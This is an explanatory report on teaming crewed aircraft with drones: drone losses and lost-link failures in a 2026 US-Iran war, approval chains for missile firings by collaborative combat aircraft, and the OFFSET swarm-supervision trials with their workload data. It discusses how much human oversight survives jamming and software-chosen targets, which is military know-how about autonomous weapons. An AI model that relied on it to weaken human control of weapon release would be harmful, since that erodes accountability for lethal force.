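Crews must also plan for losing the drone itself. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and had lost at least 45 MQ-9A Reapers by mid-August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), a Washington Post report based on unnamed officials. The Air Force and Marine Corps had about 185 Reapers when the war began, 165 of them in the Air Force. The Marines had lost none, so the Air Force had apparently lost about 27 percent of its fleet.

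Martinez (2026), in *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed*, reported in March that Iranian missiles had brought down some Reapers and incoming fire had destroyed others on the ground. On 8 July an official said that Iran had shot down 30, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). One of the Post's sources said that an unspecified number had crashed after their communications links failed. Subtracting 30 from 45 does not give the number lost to failed links, because the two figures are five weeks apart and the 45 includes losses from every cause.

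Link failures led to the loss of drones even where no missile hit them. The official did not say whether jamming caused these failures, but if it did, a lost-link plan is part of a drone's defences. An air force that recorded all its missing drones as shot down would not learn that some of them needed a better lost-link plan.

These figures suggest that the Gray Eagle would be vulnerable too. Reapers fly slowly and often low, which made them fairly easy targets for Iran and its allies. The Gray Eagle is smaller and slower, and DOT&E had already found it vulnerable in 2012. But commanders used Reapers heavily around the Strait of Hormuz, and nobody has published the number of flights, so outsiders cannot work out the loss rate per mission or apply it to the Gray Eagle.

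Commanders accept the risk of such losses because a Reaper has no crew aboard to kill or capture. The Air Force now plans to buy at least 180 cheaper drones at about $10 million each, before sensors and weapons, compared with $30 million to $50 million for an equipped Reaper. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force is giving up some survivability to reach that price. Crews who work with such drones should expect to lose some of them and practise finishing a mission without one.

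### Gray Eagle and Triton losses

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, 49 of them drones. The drones include three "MQ-1s" and a Triton. The designation MQ-1 covers both the old Predator and the Gray Eagle, the MQ-1C.

| Loss | What officials have confirmed | What is only reported or unknown |
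|---|---|---|
| "MQ-1", late May | Iran shot it down over international waters | Whether it was a Gray Eagle |
| At least two "MQ-1s", September | No public confirmation found | Unnamed officials said Iranian forces brought them down; the exact type is unknown |
| Triton, 9 April | It crashed, and nobody was hurt | Why it crashed, and exactly where |

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the May loss but would not tell TWZ which type of drone it was. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Is The U.S. Flying MQ-1 Predator Drones Again?*, thought it was more likely a Gray Eagle than a Predator. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, and the Army had Gray Eagles in the region. In April the Air Force had published photographs of Gray Eagles there and labelled them Predators. CBS News reported the September losses in *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned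 American aircraft in recent days* (2026). All three drones may well have been Gray Eagles, but officials have not confirmed that any were.

The Triton is a more puzzling case because it may have signalled a lost link. According to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026), the aircraft was returning to Sicily when its transponder sent 7400, the code for a lost link. The transponder then reportedly switched to 7700, the general emergency code. The aircraft descended from 52,000 feet to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes and seemed to be heading towards Iran when the signal disappeared.

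A lost link alone would not normally explain that descent. The Aviationist noted that an earlier American drone was understood to circle until its link returned or its fuel ran out. If the Triton had a similar procedure, then damage, a fault or hostile action may have kept it from working. A fault aboard the aircraft could also have caused both the lost link and the descent.

The Navy's safety command recorded the Triton crash as a mishap. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed*, found no indication of hostile fire, while Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* (2026) treated both enemy fire and a mechanical problem as possible. The Congressional Research Service includes the Triton in a list of combat losses but gives no cause for the crash, so the list does not settle whether enemy fire was responsible.

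### The Apache lost near Oman

Early on 9 June 2026, local time, an Army Apache on patrol went down in the sea near Oman. It was not teamed with a Gray Eagle. Central Command described a helicopter patrol, and no published account mentions a Gray Eagle.

The cause was unclear at first. President Trump said within a day that Iran had shot the helicopter down, while Central Command said it was still investigating. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* relayed a CNN report that an Iranian Shahed attack drone had hit the helicopter, but noted that the Army was investigating a transmission fault in some AH-64Es. In the latest official finding, on 14 September, the inspector general overseeing reports on the war recorded that the Apache had been shot down over the Strait of Hormuz.

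It is less certain how a Shahed could have brought down the Apache. *Apache going down near Oman a sign of air combat evolution* (Sampson, 2026) quoted an analyst who called such a hit "highly unusual", because these drones usually fly to coordinates set before launch. Another analyst, Kelly Grieco, suggested that the helicopter might have collided with the drone while trying to intercept it. The drone might also have been a more advanced version or had a fuse that set it off near the helicopter. Grieco thought a direct hit by the warhead was unlikely, because both aviators survived and seemed to have made a controlled landing on the water.

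After an Apache crashed near Oman, a 24-foot uncrewed Navy boat called a Corsair helped rescue the two aviators within about two hours. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said the boat picked them up and carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard, according to DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026). New Atlas' *Historic drone rescue of Apache crew points to future of recovery missions* reports that the aviators climbed onto the boat themselves and clung to its structure.

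It is much less clear how far the boat acted alone. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy’s Saronic Corsair USV Conducts First Drone Rescue at Sea*, Hawkins said it was chosen for the mission because of its "proximity and capability", which suggests that people decided to send it. He did not say whether a person steered it, or whether its software or an operator spotted the aviators. According to Altman's (2026) *Apache Crew Rescue Highlights Need For AI In Combat*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said in September that AI had helped troops manage uncrewed systems and bring forces together for the rescue. That describes help for the people organising the rescue and does not show how much the boat did without them.

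Even a boat steered entirely by remote control would have been valuable, because rescuers often take great risks. During the search for the crew of an F-15E lost over Iran in April, American forces deliberately destroyed two of their own MC-130J transport aircraft, and a rescue helicopter was damaged. TWZ's *AH-64 Apache Crew Rescued By Drone Boat After Going Down* suggested placing uncrewed boats along flight routes in advance. A boat like the Corsair could pick up people who can climb aboard, but an unconscious aviator would still need a human rescuer.

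### Russia's S-70

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed one jet apparently shooting down another. The wreckage fell on the Ukrainian side of the front line, and analysts identified it as a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy combat drone about the size of a fighter. Russia had designed it to work with the crewed Su-57.

Analysts widely concluded that a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57, shot down the drone after its operators lost control. The likely motive was to keep it from reaching Ukraine intact. Neither government gave an official explanation at the time, so the type of fighter, the reason for the shot and the loss of control remain unconfirmed. Either Ukrainian jamming or a fault in the drone could have broken the link.

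If the link did fail, the drone's lost-link plan apparently failed too, since a plan to return should have taken it back towards Russian territory. If the flight control system was damaged, the drone might have been unable to obey commands even with a working link. Investigators would need the drone's recorded data to tell which failure occurred.

The case also shows that a crewed aircraft can stop a nearby uncrewed partner without a data link, by shooting it down. This is a poor substitute for a working link because the fighter has to be armed and close enough, its crew must be sure they are firing at the right aircraft, and the debris may hit people below. Photographs of the wreckage reportedly showed parts of a glide bomb, which would mean the drone was carrying a weapon when it went astray.

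Shooting down the S-70 did not keep it out of Ukrainian hands, because large pieces survived the fall. A team that might have to destroy its own drone should decide beforehand who can give the order and how far the drone may stray before it is given. The crew also needs to know how long to keep trying to regain control, since each extra minute may take both aircraft deeper into enemy air defences.

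## Commanding several drones from one cockpit

An Apache crew that takes over a Gray Eagle draws its route point by point and aims its camera by hand. With four drones, the crew would have to draw four routes and aim four cameras while also flying and fighting in the helicopter. Armed forces therefore want crews to give several drones one order, with a task, an area and some limits, and let software work out the rest.

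A pilot may use both methods in the same flight. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) describes how the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent orders to an MQ-20, a jet drone that the company uses as a stand-in for newer designs. With some orders, the pilot moved the drone's waypoints, much as an Apache crew would. With others, the pilot told the drone to patrol an area of sky or engage a threat, and its software determined how.

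### One order, step by step

Suppose an Apache crew with four small scout drones wants to check a road for vehicles before flying along it. The gunner draws a 10 km by 4 km box around the road and orders the drones to report any vehicles inside it within 20 minutes. The drones may not leave the box or fly over the village in one corner.

| Choice | If the gunner steers each drone | If the gunner gives one order | What the gunner still needs to see |
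|---|---|---|---|
| Route | The gunner draws every waypoint | Software plans the routes and avoids the village | The planned routes, before the drones fly them |
| Spacing | The gunner watches the map and keeps the drones apart | Software sets the distance between them | A warning if two come too close |
| Sensor use | The gunner aims each camera | Software decides where to look and how closely | Which ground the cameras have covered, and how well |
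| Who goes where | The gunner picks a drone for each part of the road | Software divides the box, perhaps giving the nearest part to the drone with least fuel | Which drone has which part, and any change |

The software might split the box into four strips of 10 square kilometres. Halfway through its strip, one drone finds a truck and starts to follow it. Unless another drone takes over, 5 square kilometres, or an eighth of the box, will stay unsearched. A display showing "one vehicle found" would be accurate, yet the crew could fly towards a second vehicle in the unsearched area. The gunner never specified whether following a truck mattered more than finishing the search, so the drone followed the priority set by the software's developers.

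A gunner steering a drone's camera can turn the drone away from a school that appears on the screen. Drones carrying out a task-level order will avoid the school only if someone marked it beforehand or the software can recognise it. The crew should be able to see the plan before the drones carry it out, and to change one drone's route without cancelling the whole order.

Sending one message is quicker than drawing four routes, but faster orders barely reduced the pilot's workload in the Air Force Institute of Technology's model of a fighter pilot with three drones. Buyers who watch a quick order demonstrated should also ask how long the crew spent checking how the drones carried it out.

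### What comes after the Gray Eagle

The Gray Eagle, the Apache's main partner, is getting old. In May 2025 the Army's secretary and chief of staff announced that the Army would stop buying "obsolete UAVs like the Gray Eagle", according to TWZ's *Stop Buying MQ-1C Gray Eagle Drones Army’s Top Leadership Decrees*. The Army had acquired at least 204 by 2019 and still has many of them. It plans to upgrade and keep the newer ones and phase out the older ones around 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Army launches ‘challenge’ to find division-level Gray Eagle replacement*. The law also bars the Army from retiring the Gray Eagle without an adequate replacement, so its future may depend partly on what counts as adequate.

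In December 2025 the Army asked companies about a replacement for the Gray Eagle that could fly long missions, carry different payloads and operate without a runway. Such a drone could move with a division instead of depending on an airfield that an enemy can find and attack. By October 2026 the Army was still preparing its formal request for proposals. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Plans Gray Eagle Replacement RFP Soon* reports that the request will emphasise a broader architecture over any single aircraft, which presumably means software and connections that several types could share.

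The Army hopes to equip a first unit by fiscal 2028, which ends that September. With less than two years left, it had yet to invite bids, so it would probably have to pick an aircraft that already flies or is close to flying. Aviation Week's *Shield AI Pitches X-Bat To Replace U.S. Army Gray Eagle Fleet* reports that the drone company Shield AI plans to offer its X-Bat. General Atomics could propose an aircraft developed from its Mojave, which has taken off from a rough dirt strip.

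Arizona's National Guard will get eight of the modernised Gray Eagle 25M by September 2027 and four more by the end of 2029, according to *Arizona Guard first to field Gray Eagle 25M drone* (Terrill, 2026). Congress has funded three Guard units to fly the aircraft. General Atomics says the Guard wants one unit in each of its eight infantry divisions, which would take 96 aircraft if each had 12, as Arizona's will. The company told TWZ that the new versions resembled the original "in name only", citing changes such as a faster flight computer and a ground station that soldiers can set up in a tent.

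Apache crews may therefore spend several years working with old Gray Eagles, new ones and a successor. A shared architecture could reduce their work of collecting data-link settings for each type, but only if the older drones get it too.

### Launched effects and helicopter wingmen

The Army is also giving drones some of the work it had planned for a new helicopter. In February 2024 it ended development of a crewed scout and attack helicopter because it doubted it could afford two new helicopter types at once. GAO's *Future Vertical Lift* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Army would rely on future drones for some reconnaissance and attack missions. The Army had also proposed ending a programme for a new scouting drone and speeding up work on launched effects, but officials told the auditors that these changes were not final.

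Launched effects released from an aircraft can scout ahead without flying all the way from a base. In March 2026 the Army named three companies, AEVEX, Griffon and Dragoon, to supply the first long-range models. Buchanan and Thovson (2026), in *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects*, said that production and delivery to units would begin that year, but did not give quantities or explain how many of these drones one crew would direct. Shephard's *New US Army UH-60M Black Hawk order bridges uncertain path to MV-75* includes a photograph labelled as a Black Hawk deploying launched effects at an exercise in July 2026. The photograph is evidence that the Army has tried releasing them from a helicopter, but it cannot show who controlled them afterwards.

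A helicopter wingman would be larger, carry heavier sensors or weapons, and normally return after a mission. Brigadier General Cain Baker, who led the Army's work on future helicopters, said in October 2025 that the Army might deliver one "over the next couple of years". He thought it would add aircraft to a formation while reducing the number of aviators in the air. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Army Pursues Helicopter Wingman Capability by FY26* (2025), the Army planned to assess what companies could offer in an experiment between January and March 2026. The Army wanted the experiment to help it write a requirement, so it was still some way from buying an aircraft.

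Boeing has proposed a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and turns its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. It would reach 200 to 250 knots and carry 1,000 to 2,000 pounds. Boeing was asking the Army how crews could manage it from their existing cockpits.

In July 2026, Anduril unveiled Thunder, an armed tiltrotor, and proposed that one crewed helicopter lead several of them. Each could carry ten air-to-ground missiles, 16 launched effects or 76 rockets, according to Simkins (2026) in *Thunderstruck*. Simkins wrote that the U.S. military would "soon field" such a wingman, but Anduril was presenting a new product, and the performance figures are the company's own.

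Three Thunders with ten missiles each would add 30 missiles to an Apache's 16. Someone would have to judge every target those missiles were fired at, and in the 2007 simulator study even one drone distracted some gunners from other tasks. Anduril justifies the Thunder by arguing that cheap air defences and small attack drones have made flying near the ground very dangerous for crews. That is a good reason to send an uncrewed aircraft first, but one wingman could give a crew much of this protection.

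### The first fighter wingmen

Air forces are further ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force has ordered two types into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The Vengeance can carry missiles inside its body, which helps it avoid radar, while the Fury carries them under its wings. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software that flies them. Testing an aircraft with one company's software may therefore not reliably predict how it would behave with another's.

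Boeing developed the MQ-28A Ghost Bat in Australia. In December 2025 the Australian government announced about A$1.4 billion to turn it into an operational aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). The funding includes money for six operational aircraft and a prototype of an improved version.

The table covers the main flights in which a crew or operator commanded one of these drones or a stand-in.

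| Date | Drone | Who commanded it, and from where | What the software did | Weapon, and who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | MQ-20 | An F-22 pilot, with a tablet in the cockpit | Flew a mock mission as the pilot directed | None |
| 8 December 2025 | MQ-28A | An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | Moved into position and fired once authorised | An AIM-120 missile destroyed a target drone; the E-7A gave approval |
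| Announced February 2026 | MQ-20 | An F-22 pilot, from the cockpit | Carried out manoeuvres, a patrol and a threat-engagement task | No firing reported |
| Reported February 2026 | YFQ-42A | An operator on the ground | Followed commands for more than four hours | No firing reported |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | An operator, location unknown | Carried out the firing sequence within set limits | An AIM-120 fired at a digital target; the operator ordered it |
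| Early October 2026 | YFQ-44A | An F-22 pilot, from the cockpit | Chose how to carry out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | None |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Unknown | Unknown | An AIM-120 fired at a digital target; approver unknown |

Each flight in the table involved one drone, so none tested a pilot commanding several, although that is the programme's main purpose. In October, the Air Force described the F-22 pilot as an airborne "quarterback" but specified that the pilot directed "a single YFQ-44A" (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Both new drones had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but those fighters were not controlling them, so a photograph of a fighter and a drone in formation is weak evidence that the two can work as a team.

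Defense One (2025) reported that General Atomics paid for the October 2025 flight while competing for the Air Force's contract. By contrast, the flight Military Times (2026) covered, in which an operator commanded a YFQ-42A from the ground, used Collins's software on the Air Force's own prototype.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* describes later sorties that an Air Force experimental unit prepared and flew without Anduril's staff or test pilots in charge. This is better evidence than a company demonstration, though the account comes from the unit's commander and the manufacturer. The YFQ-42A has had at least one serious failure, a crash in the Californian desert. The Air Force grounded the type for about a month and resumed flights in May 2026.

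Larger trials may reveal more about teamwork. In September the Air Force announced that the drones would join Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). If a pilot commands two or more drones there, useful results would include which orders the pilot forgot or gave late.

### Who approved the missiles

The Australian firing has the clearest publicly reported chain of command. Boeing (2025) reported that the MQ-28A, the E-7A and an F/A-18F fighter took off from separate places. An operator aboard the E-7A then took "custodianship" of the drone, becoming responsible for its safety and for overseeing the engagement. The fighter found and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The drone adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

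Air Marshal Stephen Chappell also said the authority to fire passed through the E-7A, according to a December 2025 report by Defense-Aerospace. Neither Boeing nor the government has published which sensors or data links the team relied on just before launch. An investigator would need those details after a mistaken attack, because the E-7A's operator may have approved the shot using only information from the fighter.

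The Australian Department of Defence (2025) called the MQ-28A one of the first aircraft of its kind to hit an aerial target with a live weapon. Turkey's Kızılelma drone had reportedly done so a little earlier. In the Australian trial, the crew already knew what the target was, so nobody had to work out whether it was hostile.

The American test in July used a target that existed only in software. Anduril told Breaking Defense, for *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), that its software received a track of the target, an operator ordered an attack and the drone fired as instructed. Breaking Defense called the missile live, but a spokesperson told Air Force Times, for *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), that it was inert. Both could be right if the missile had a working motor but no explosive warhead. The Air Force's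 chief of staff said it was "tracking the target".

The U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same statement, General Dale White said the tests showed that the drones could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person approves the attack and software then handles the positioning and timing. If the operator also chose the target, the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

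But "parameters" could mean one identified aircraft, which leaves the choice of target with the operator, or anything hostile in a certain block of sky, which could let software choose. The Air Force also said the operator keeps command of the drone "at all times", but nobody can guarantee that if an enemy jams the link. The Air Force has not published what would happen to an approval already given if the link failed.

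There is even less information about the November firing. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, places it over a Navy range at China Lake in California, and Rogoway explains why firing from an internal bay matters for stealth. Neither identifies who commanded the drone or approved the shot. The general policy still applied, but it does not show who made those decisions.

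### A pilot or a dedicated operator

The Australian trial used a dedicated operator to control drones, while the American flights left this to the pilot of a single-seat F-22. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reported in 2025 that the Air Force expected the F-22 to be the first airborne controller for its new drones.

A pilot flying near the drones has some advantages. The short radio link is harder to jam, and the pilot can see how the fight is changing without waiting for someone else to describe it. If the drones lose contact with a distant control station, the pilot may still be able to redirect them.

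Pilots are likely to be busiest when the drones require the most attention. In the three-drone model, a radio call during an attack was enough to overload the pilot. A request for approval to fire might arrive at that moment, and a pilot with two seconds to spare may accept whatever the software suggests. The F-22 flights so far have not tested this properly, because each involved one drone and no real enemy.

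An operator aboard an aircraft like the E-7A can give the drones much steadier attention. In the Australian trial, this also let the Super Hornet's crew concentrate on the target. But the operator knows only what arrives on a screen or over the radio, and has to agree with the fighter crew on which target they mean. An enemy also has good reason to attack an aircraft that controls several drones. A ground operator is safer but usually depends on a longer communications link.

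A sensible division of work would make the operator responsible for the drones, including their fuel, airspace and route home, and let the pilot send a few simple orders such as "search there" or "come back". The team would need to name one person who can approve the use of a weapon, since the pilot and operator might each assume that the other had checked the target. They would also need a rule for who takes over if either is shot down.

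The Apache's second crew member helps less than it seems, because even the gunners in the 2007 study had a separate operator available to fly their one drone. Until a trial shows that gunners can manage without such an operator, the Army should probably keep one on the ground in any team with more than one drone.

The Air Force could test whether a dedicated drone operator helps by having the same pilots fly the same mission with and without one. Testers should add radio calls and a faulty drone during the attack. They should count wrong approvals and missed faults as well as targets hit, because a pilot who approves every suggestion may get the fastest results.

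### Cheap numbers or capable aircraft

The best argument for cheap drones is that a team can lose some and keep working. A commander who loses two of eight simple scouts still has three-quarters of the team, but if the team has only one excellent drone, a single missile may destroy all of it. The Reaper losses over Iran have strengthened this argument. Udinmwen (2026), in *America's next combat drone could trade premium price tags*, reported in July that those losses had pushed the United States to look for a cheaper alternative. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the Army in April 2025 to prioritize "inexpensive drone swarms".

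A General Atomics spokesman told TWZ that small "backpack drones" have their place but cannot replace the Gray Eagle, which can carry better sensors and stay up much longer. The company also reported that a Gray Eagle with long-range sensors found targets during an Army exercise in March 2025 while flying high and far enough away to stay out of reach of enemy fire. This is fairly weak evidence, because the company sells the drone and the exercise had no real missiles. But a small drone with a short-range camera does have to fly closer to see the same vehicle.

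Collaborative combat aircraft fall somewhere between the two. The Air Force says they cost a third as much as an F-35A. Breaking Defense puts the fighter at $83 million, so each drone would cost about $28 million, and 500 would cost about $14 billion. A single drone would cost nearly as much as an equipped Reaper, which the Air Force already wants to replace with something much cheaper. Commanders may be reluctant to risk such an expensive drone, which would defeat part of its purpose.

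Later designs could cost more or less. The Air Force has given early contracts for a second group to nine companies, which it has not named. In May 2026, members of the House Armed Services Committee worried that future drones might need enough range, speed and electrical power to deploy from the United States, because Chinese missiles threaten bases in the western Pacific. The chief of staff replied that the drones could "hop" between bases. More range would reduce the need for those stops, but it would probably raise the price and reduce the number the Air Force could buy.

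Cheap drones also take as much of a crew's attention as expensive ones, and possibly more if they break down often. If a gunner has time to supervise four, buying ten would leave six without proper supervision. Buying more makes sense only if the Army adds operators or if one order can cover the whole group.

A mixed team might work better than either extreme. General Atomics has experimented with using the Gray Eagle 25M to release small drones towards enemy air defences and relay their findings. This could let the expensive aircraft stay back while cheap drones take the risk. But if the small drones could send their findings only through the Gray Eagle, losing it would cut them all off, so the team would need a second relay or a direct link from the drones to the Apache.

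## Supervising a swarm

A crew can give one order to a large group of drones only if the drones can divide the work themselves. In such a group, called a swarm, the drones coordinate with one another, and people direct the group instead of each vehicle. If one drone failed during a search, the others could take over its part without a new order. Ten drones flown by ten pilots are not a swarm, even if they fly close together, and somebody would have to reassign the work of any that failed.

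Writers disagree about how much drones must do for themselves to count as a swarm. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks excludes groups in which one person operates many drones or the drones follow a leader, because such groups cannot adapt all at once when the situation changes. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, used a broader definition on the same site, which includes groups that take every task from one central planner. The broader definition is more useful for judging oversight, because the best-documented American trials relied heavily on central software.

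### Four ways to coordinate

Scharre listed four methods, from the most centralised to the least. They differ in how much a supervisor can see, predict and stop.

| Method | How it works | What a supervisor can see | What they can predict | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone its task | The whole plan, as long as the drones report | Each drone's next task, unless the plan changes | The whole swarm, if the planner and the links work |
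| Chain of leaders | Leaders direct small squads and report upwards | The leaders' reports, but perhaps not every member | What each squad will do, but less about its members | A squad, if its leader passes on the order |
| Agreement among members | Drones vote or bid for tasks | The result, once news of it arrives | Which jobs the swarm will do, but not always which drone will do them | The drones that hear the order, directly or through others |
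| Simple local rules | Each drone reacts to the drones near it | The swarm's overall shape and direction | The general pattern, but not one drone's path | The drones that hear the order |

Central control is the easiest to supervise, but it makes every drone depend on one system. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on a swarm built by Northrop Grumman, reports that if the central tasking software failed or lost contact with a robot, the operator could no longer command that robot. A chain of leaders spreads this risk, though losing a leader could cut off a whole squad until another drone took over.

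Northrop Grumman's team also tried having swarm members agree among themselves, using software from Heron Systems in which the robots bid for tasks in an auction. A robot out of contact with the command station could still take on work if it could reach other robots, but a supervisor may learn the auction's result late. If the swarm splits into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, each might reach its own agreement.

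Under simple local rules, a drone might keep a set distance from its neighbours and fly in roughly the same direction as them, like a bird in a flock. No drone needs to know the whole plan. A supervisor can change the swarm's pattern by changing the rules, but would struggle to explain why one drone turned left at a particular moment.

Some designs combine these methods. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a swarm whose user marks the most important areas on a tablet. Each drone compares where the swarm has spent its time with where the user wanted it to go, then moves to reduce the difference. The user does not have to manage each drone, but the paper left the effect on the user's mental effort for later tests.

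The military argument for decentralised methods is that they let a swarm keep coordinating under jamming. But the same jamming stops a supervisor from seeing what the swarm is doing.

### The OFFSET trials

The most detailed public evidence on supervising a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the programme's aim as letting small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots. The final trial took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led one of the two teams.

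The robots had to search the town, find an important target and secure it. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and clues. The robots simulated combat over Bluetooth, and one that came too close to a hostile marker could drop out until it reached a "medic".

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon team's swarm. The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. They could start parts of a prepared plan or order new tasks, such as surveying a building. Central software could choose suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route.

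The researchers collected data over 12 shifts, four of them with only simulated robots. One person commanded each shift except the last, when both commanders worked together and only one provided workload data. A chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter recorded signs of effort. Software used these recordings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds and counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

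| Period | Workload estimates | Overloaded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1 percent |
| 11 November, 26 simulated robots | 761 | 72 | 9.5 percent |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2 percent |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7 percent |
| 17 November, early afternoon, with a failing network | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1 percent |
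| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders with 190 real and simulated robots | 1,046 | 0 | 0 percent |

The 377 overloaded estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The paper gives their share as 3.2 percent, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Workload crossed the limit in eight of the 12 shifts. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to give orders through a system that kept failing.

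The number of robots was a poor guide to workload. The shift with the highest share of overload had only 26 robots, all simulated. Both commanders said choosing robots one by one was hard work. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose, and once had to pick out the simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both also found it tiring to switch between the virtual town and colleagues who asked for information or gave new instructions.

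### Why "one person supervised 100 robots" is incomplete

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the question in the paper's title with "Absolutely". The claim is true in the sense that one commander deployed 103 different robots during a shift on 16 November. Only 91 real robots were available, so at least 12 must have been simulated. The total also covers the whole shift, and many of the robots were not active at the same time.

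Northrop Grumman's team reached a higher number, with one operator controlling 174 robots at once. The operator entered the orders, but a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer monitored the robots' condition, and another person managed operations in the field. Eight or nine more people helped with deployment and safety. The robots navigated too poorly to enter buildings reliably, so the team mostly did reconnaissance.

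The Raytheon team also had people changing batteries and watching for danger. Running 100 drones with ten people is still an achievement, since it takes far fewer people than using 100 pilots. But an army that planned for one soldier per swarm would soon be short of staff.

Identifying objects was also much easier than it would be in combat, because a robot's camera only had to read a printed code, which software then looked up. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier trials but found it of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections. A commander who had to judge whether a real person was armed would have needed better evidence than this system could provide.

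The workload figures are uncertain too. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for years, so a newly trained soldier would probably find it harder. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job consists largely of looking at a display. But stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3.1 percent.

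The commanders rated their own workload at an average of 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged about 47. Apache crews in the 2007 simulator study also rated their workload lower than the experts who watched them did. In both cases, feeling in control was weak evidence that a person could take on more work.

Adams and colleagues also did not publish a count of wrong orders or missed hazards, which is a bigger omission for anyone judging oversight. Their study shows that a trained person could keep giving orders to a large swarm, but not how well that person understood what the swarm was doing. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

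A low workload score can leave out serious problems, such as those on 17 November. The commander launched a plan at 13:31 in gusty wind, and drones of an older type began falling almost immediately. The display was not receiving the robots' positions, and the commander could not start ordering those drones back until 13:37. During another connection problem, the display was at least half a minute out of date.

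### Newer studies

Researchers have since studied some of these problems under more controlled conditions. Three 2026 studies used simulated drones, and two included human participants.

| Study | Human participants | Simulated drones | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues, April | 34 people recruited online | 4 to 24 | Noticing a missing drone as the swarm's size changed |
| Xu and colleagues, November | 6 experienced drone pilots | 5, 10 and 15 | Supervising a building inspection |
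| Sautenkov and colleagues, October | None | 1 to 5 | Turning one written order into a search |

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed participants seven-second clips of drones flying across a map. One drone disappeared, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to report equal or higher workload than when it had been that size all along. After small increases, they tended to report equal or lower workload.

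These effects faded when the swarm changed by eight drones or more, and accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. If the pattern holds in real missions, a supervisor who loses drones a few at a time may not find the task much easier, and reinforcements may be easier to manage if they arrive gradually. But the effects were modest, and software could easily report a missing drone. The participants also did not have to give orders or decide how to respond to a loss.

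The six pilots in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) had a more realistic job. They wore a headset showing a three-dimensional model of a city and had seven minutes to inspect as much of five buildings as possible while keeping the drones safe. The researchers paused the simulation three times, hid the display and asked them what was happening.

| Drones | Workload on the Bedford scale | Awareness of the drones' status, out of 1 | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
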